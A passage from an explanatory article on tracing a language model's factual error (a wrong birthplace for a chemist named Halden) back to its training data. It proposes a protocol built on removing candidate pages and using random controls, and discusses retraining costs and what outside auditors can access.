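The influence ranking was therefore useful, but it didn't show whether the original examples mattered, which a diagnosis needs to establish. Deleting the examples tests this, and here deletion mostly made no clear difference. Rewriting an example only shows what the model learns from the changed version. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They use influence only to choose which examples to rewrite, and don't treat the result as a test of the influence estimate.

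Deletion does not always fail. Removing high-ranked text had large effects in the grammar experiments by Dai and colleagues and in CATT's removal test, and it reduced errors in planted-error studies. Luo and colleagues studied a broad habit that thousands of examples may teach, so other examples could make up for the 1,600 missing ones. Whether a model admits that it has no information about Halden's birthplace probably depends on a similarly broad habit.

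### A protocol for the Halden error

These experiments suggest a way to test a diagnosis of the Halden error. The numbers are invented.

1. **Resample.** The investigator asks for Halden's birthplace many times, in several wordings and with no other documents in the prompt, and finds that Vienna keeps coming back.
2. **State the contrast.** The question is why the model answers Vienna rather than Graz. Any other city also counts as false, and the investigator records "I don't know" separately.
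3. **Gather candidates.** BM25 finds pages that name Halden, a search by meaning finds paraphrases, and an influence estimate adds pages that look irrelevant. Together they produce 40 pages.
4. **Retrain on the full data.** Five models with different seeds each answer 20 times at temperature 1. Of the 100 answers, 80 are false.
5. **Remove the candidates as a group.** Unrelated text of the same length takes their place. Five more models, with the same five seeds, give 15 false answers in 100.
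6. **Remove a random group.** The investigator replaces 40 other pages of similar length and from similar websites. Five models give 79 false answers.
7. **Check unrelated facts.** All fifteen models answer questions about other chemists' birthplaces and about subjects such as geography.

The fourth step checks whether the original error was due to chance in one training run. If models retrained on the full data mostly give the correct answer, Graz, then a correct answer after the removal would not show that the removed data caused the error.

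The investigator should fix the list of pages and the scoring before retraining, because otherwise it is easy to find a wording or seed that gives the expected result. A stricter control would remove 40 pages about other Austrian chemists. If that had the same effect as removing the candidate pages, the topic of the pages would matter more than their statements about Halden.

### What each pattern would show

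| False answers without the candidates | False answers without random pages | Other facts | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79 | Unchanged | The candidates as a group helped to cause the error |
| 15 | 79 | Other birthplaces get worse | The candidates teach a general way of answering such questions |
| 47 | 79 | Unchanged | The candidates contribute, but something else also supports the error |
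| 15 | 18 | Unchanged | The choice of pages made little difference |
| 78 | 79 | Unchanged | The removal had no detectable effect |

The fourth pattern would be suspicious, because removing 40 random pages should hardly matter. The most likely explanation is an accidental difference between the first five models and the other ten, such as a new version of the training software.

Totals can also hide differences between seeds. A total of 15 false answers in 100 could come from five models that each gave three in 20, in which case the removal had much the same effect every time. It could also come from a single model that gave all 15, in which case the removal worked in four runs and largely failed in the fifth. Because the 100 answers come from only five training runs, they don't count as 100 independent tests of the removal.

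The result is hardest to interpret when changing the data and retraining has no detectable effect. The search may have missed the responsible pages or some copies of them. The model may be guessing from hundreds of biographies, or the cause may be fine-tuning data that the investigator didn't search.

The cause may lie outside any stored dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training makes the whole text more likely if the answer is right. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied false statements that models made while reasoning towards right answers. After training had rewarded such a statement, the models' tendency to choose it in a multiple-choice test rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training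 set. Models memorised statements they had later retracted just as strongly as others.

So the model could have written "born in Vienna, or perhaps Graz" while correctly answering a question about Halden's research, and training could have reinforced both cities as her birthplace. No page would contain the error, and removing pages would not undo it. A developer could look for the error only by having kept the text that the model wrote during training. This possibility is worth checking but isn't the likely explanation, because the measured effect is small and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often a model would volunteer the false statement.

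### Why a correction doesn't identify the cause

Suppose a developer adds 50 pages that give Graz as the answer, retrains the model and gets the right answer. The original error could still have come from the three Vienna pages, from a guess based on other chemists, or from the model's own reasoning, since enough text about Graz could overcome any of them. The same problem arises if the developer changes the answer in the 40 candidates to Graz, because the new text could correct the model's answer even if the old text had nothing to do with the error.

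Removing pages gives better evidence, but it identifies only the group responsible. Perhaps only three of the 40 pages mattered. The investigator could remove half of the group at a time, but this can fail if each half contains a page that is enough to produce the error on its own.

Putting pages back helps with this problem. The investigator removes all 40 pages, adds one back, and retrains the model. If the model outputs "Vienna" again, that page is sufficient given the rest of the data. If three different pages each bring the error back, it had several sufficient causes, and no single publisher's page was necessary. Testing every combination of those three pages takes eight versions of the data, or 40 models if each version is trained with five seeds. All 40 pages have about a trillion combinations, so the investigator has to guess which ones are worth testing.

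### Cost

The protocol needs fifteen trained models for one wrong birthplace, and no developer would pay for fifteen full pre-training runs to correct it. The computation required depends heavily on when the candidate pages appeared in training, because each run can start from a checkpoint just before the first of them. If they all appeared in the last 5% of pre-training, the fifteen runs would take three quarters as much computation as one full run. If the first appeared a fifth of the way through, they would take as much as twelve full runs, plus fine-tuning each time.

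Partial retraining also tests a narrower question, because all fifteen models share their early training and so vary less than models trained from the start. Ending the run soon after training on the candidates, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with their documents, saves even more compute but measures only the immediate effect, which later training might erase.

The test takes much less compute if the suspected examples come from fine-tuning. In *DATE-LM*, fine-tuning on about 10,000 conversations took roughly 4 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 1 billion parameters and 24 hours for one with 8 billion. Those runs trained only a small set of added weights, so full fine-tuning would take more compute.

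A small proxy model could help choose the candidates. Luo and colleagues ranked examples with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and rewrote the top examples when training their other three models. The effects varied but were generally much larger than those of rewriting random examples. However, the two OLMo 2 models shared only 41.5% of their top-ranked examples, and the rankings were for a broad habit, not a single fact.

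Developers could also spread the cost of retraining by running many tests in a single training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in one training run with 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the data in total. They reproduced the main results of five earlier studies, and the changes had little effect on the model's overall performance. They also developed a way to check in advance whether the experiments would interfere with one another. They continued training an existing model on the data for different experiments and found the interactions negligible.

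A developer with 100 complaints about unrelated facts could do something similar with two training runs. The first would leave out the candidates for 50 complaints chosen at random, and the second would leave out the candidates for the remaining 50. Each half would serve as the control for the other. This would show how often the diagnoses are right, though noise would still make any single diagnosis uncertain. It would work less well if all the complaints were about Austrian chemists, because removing pages about one chemist could change the answers about another.

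### Access

An outsider usually can't run any version of the protocol on a commercial model, because it requires the training data, their order, the code and, for partial retraining, checkpoints that include the state of the training algorithm. Even counting the relevant documents can be impossible. Because GPT-3's training data were not public, Kandpal and colleagues had to estimate its counts from a public collection.

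An outside investigator could add the suspected pages to the training data of an open model instead. If that model starts to answer Vienna, the pages can cause the error. This doesn't show that the commercial model trained on those pages, or that they had the same effect alongside its other data.

With the developer's cooperation, an auditor could get a better test without seeing the whole dataset. The two could agree in writing on the questions, the candidate pages, the random control and the scoring, and the developer could run the training. The auditor would still need a way to verify that the developer searched all the relevant data and removed the pages it said it removed.
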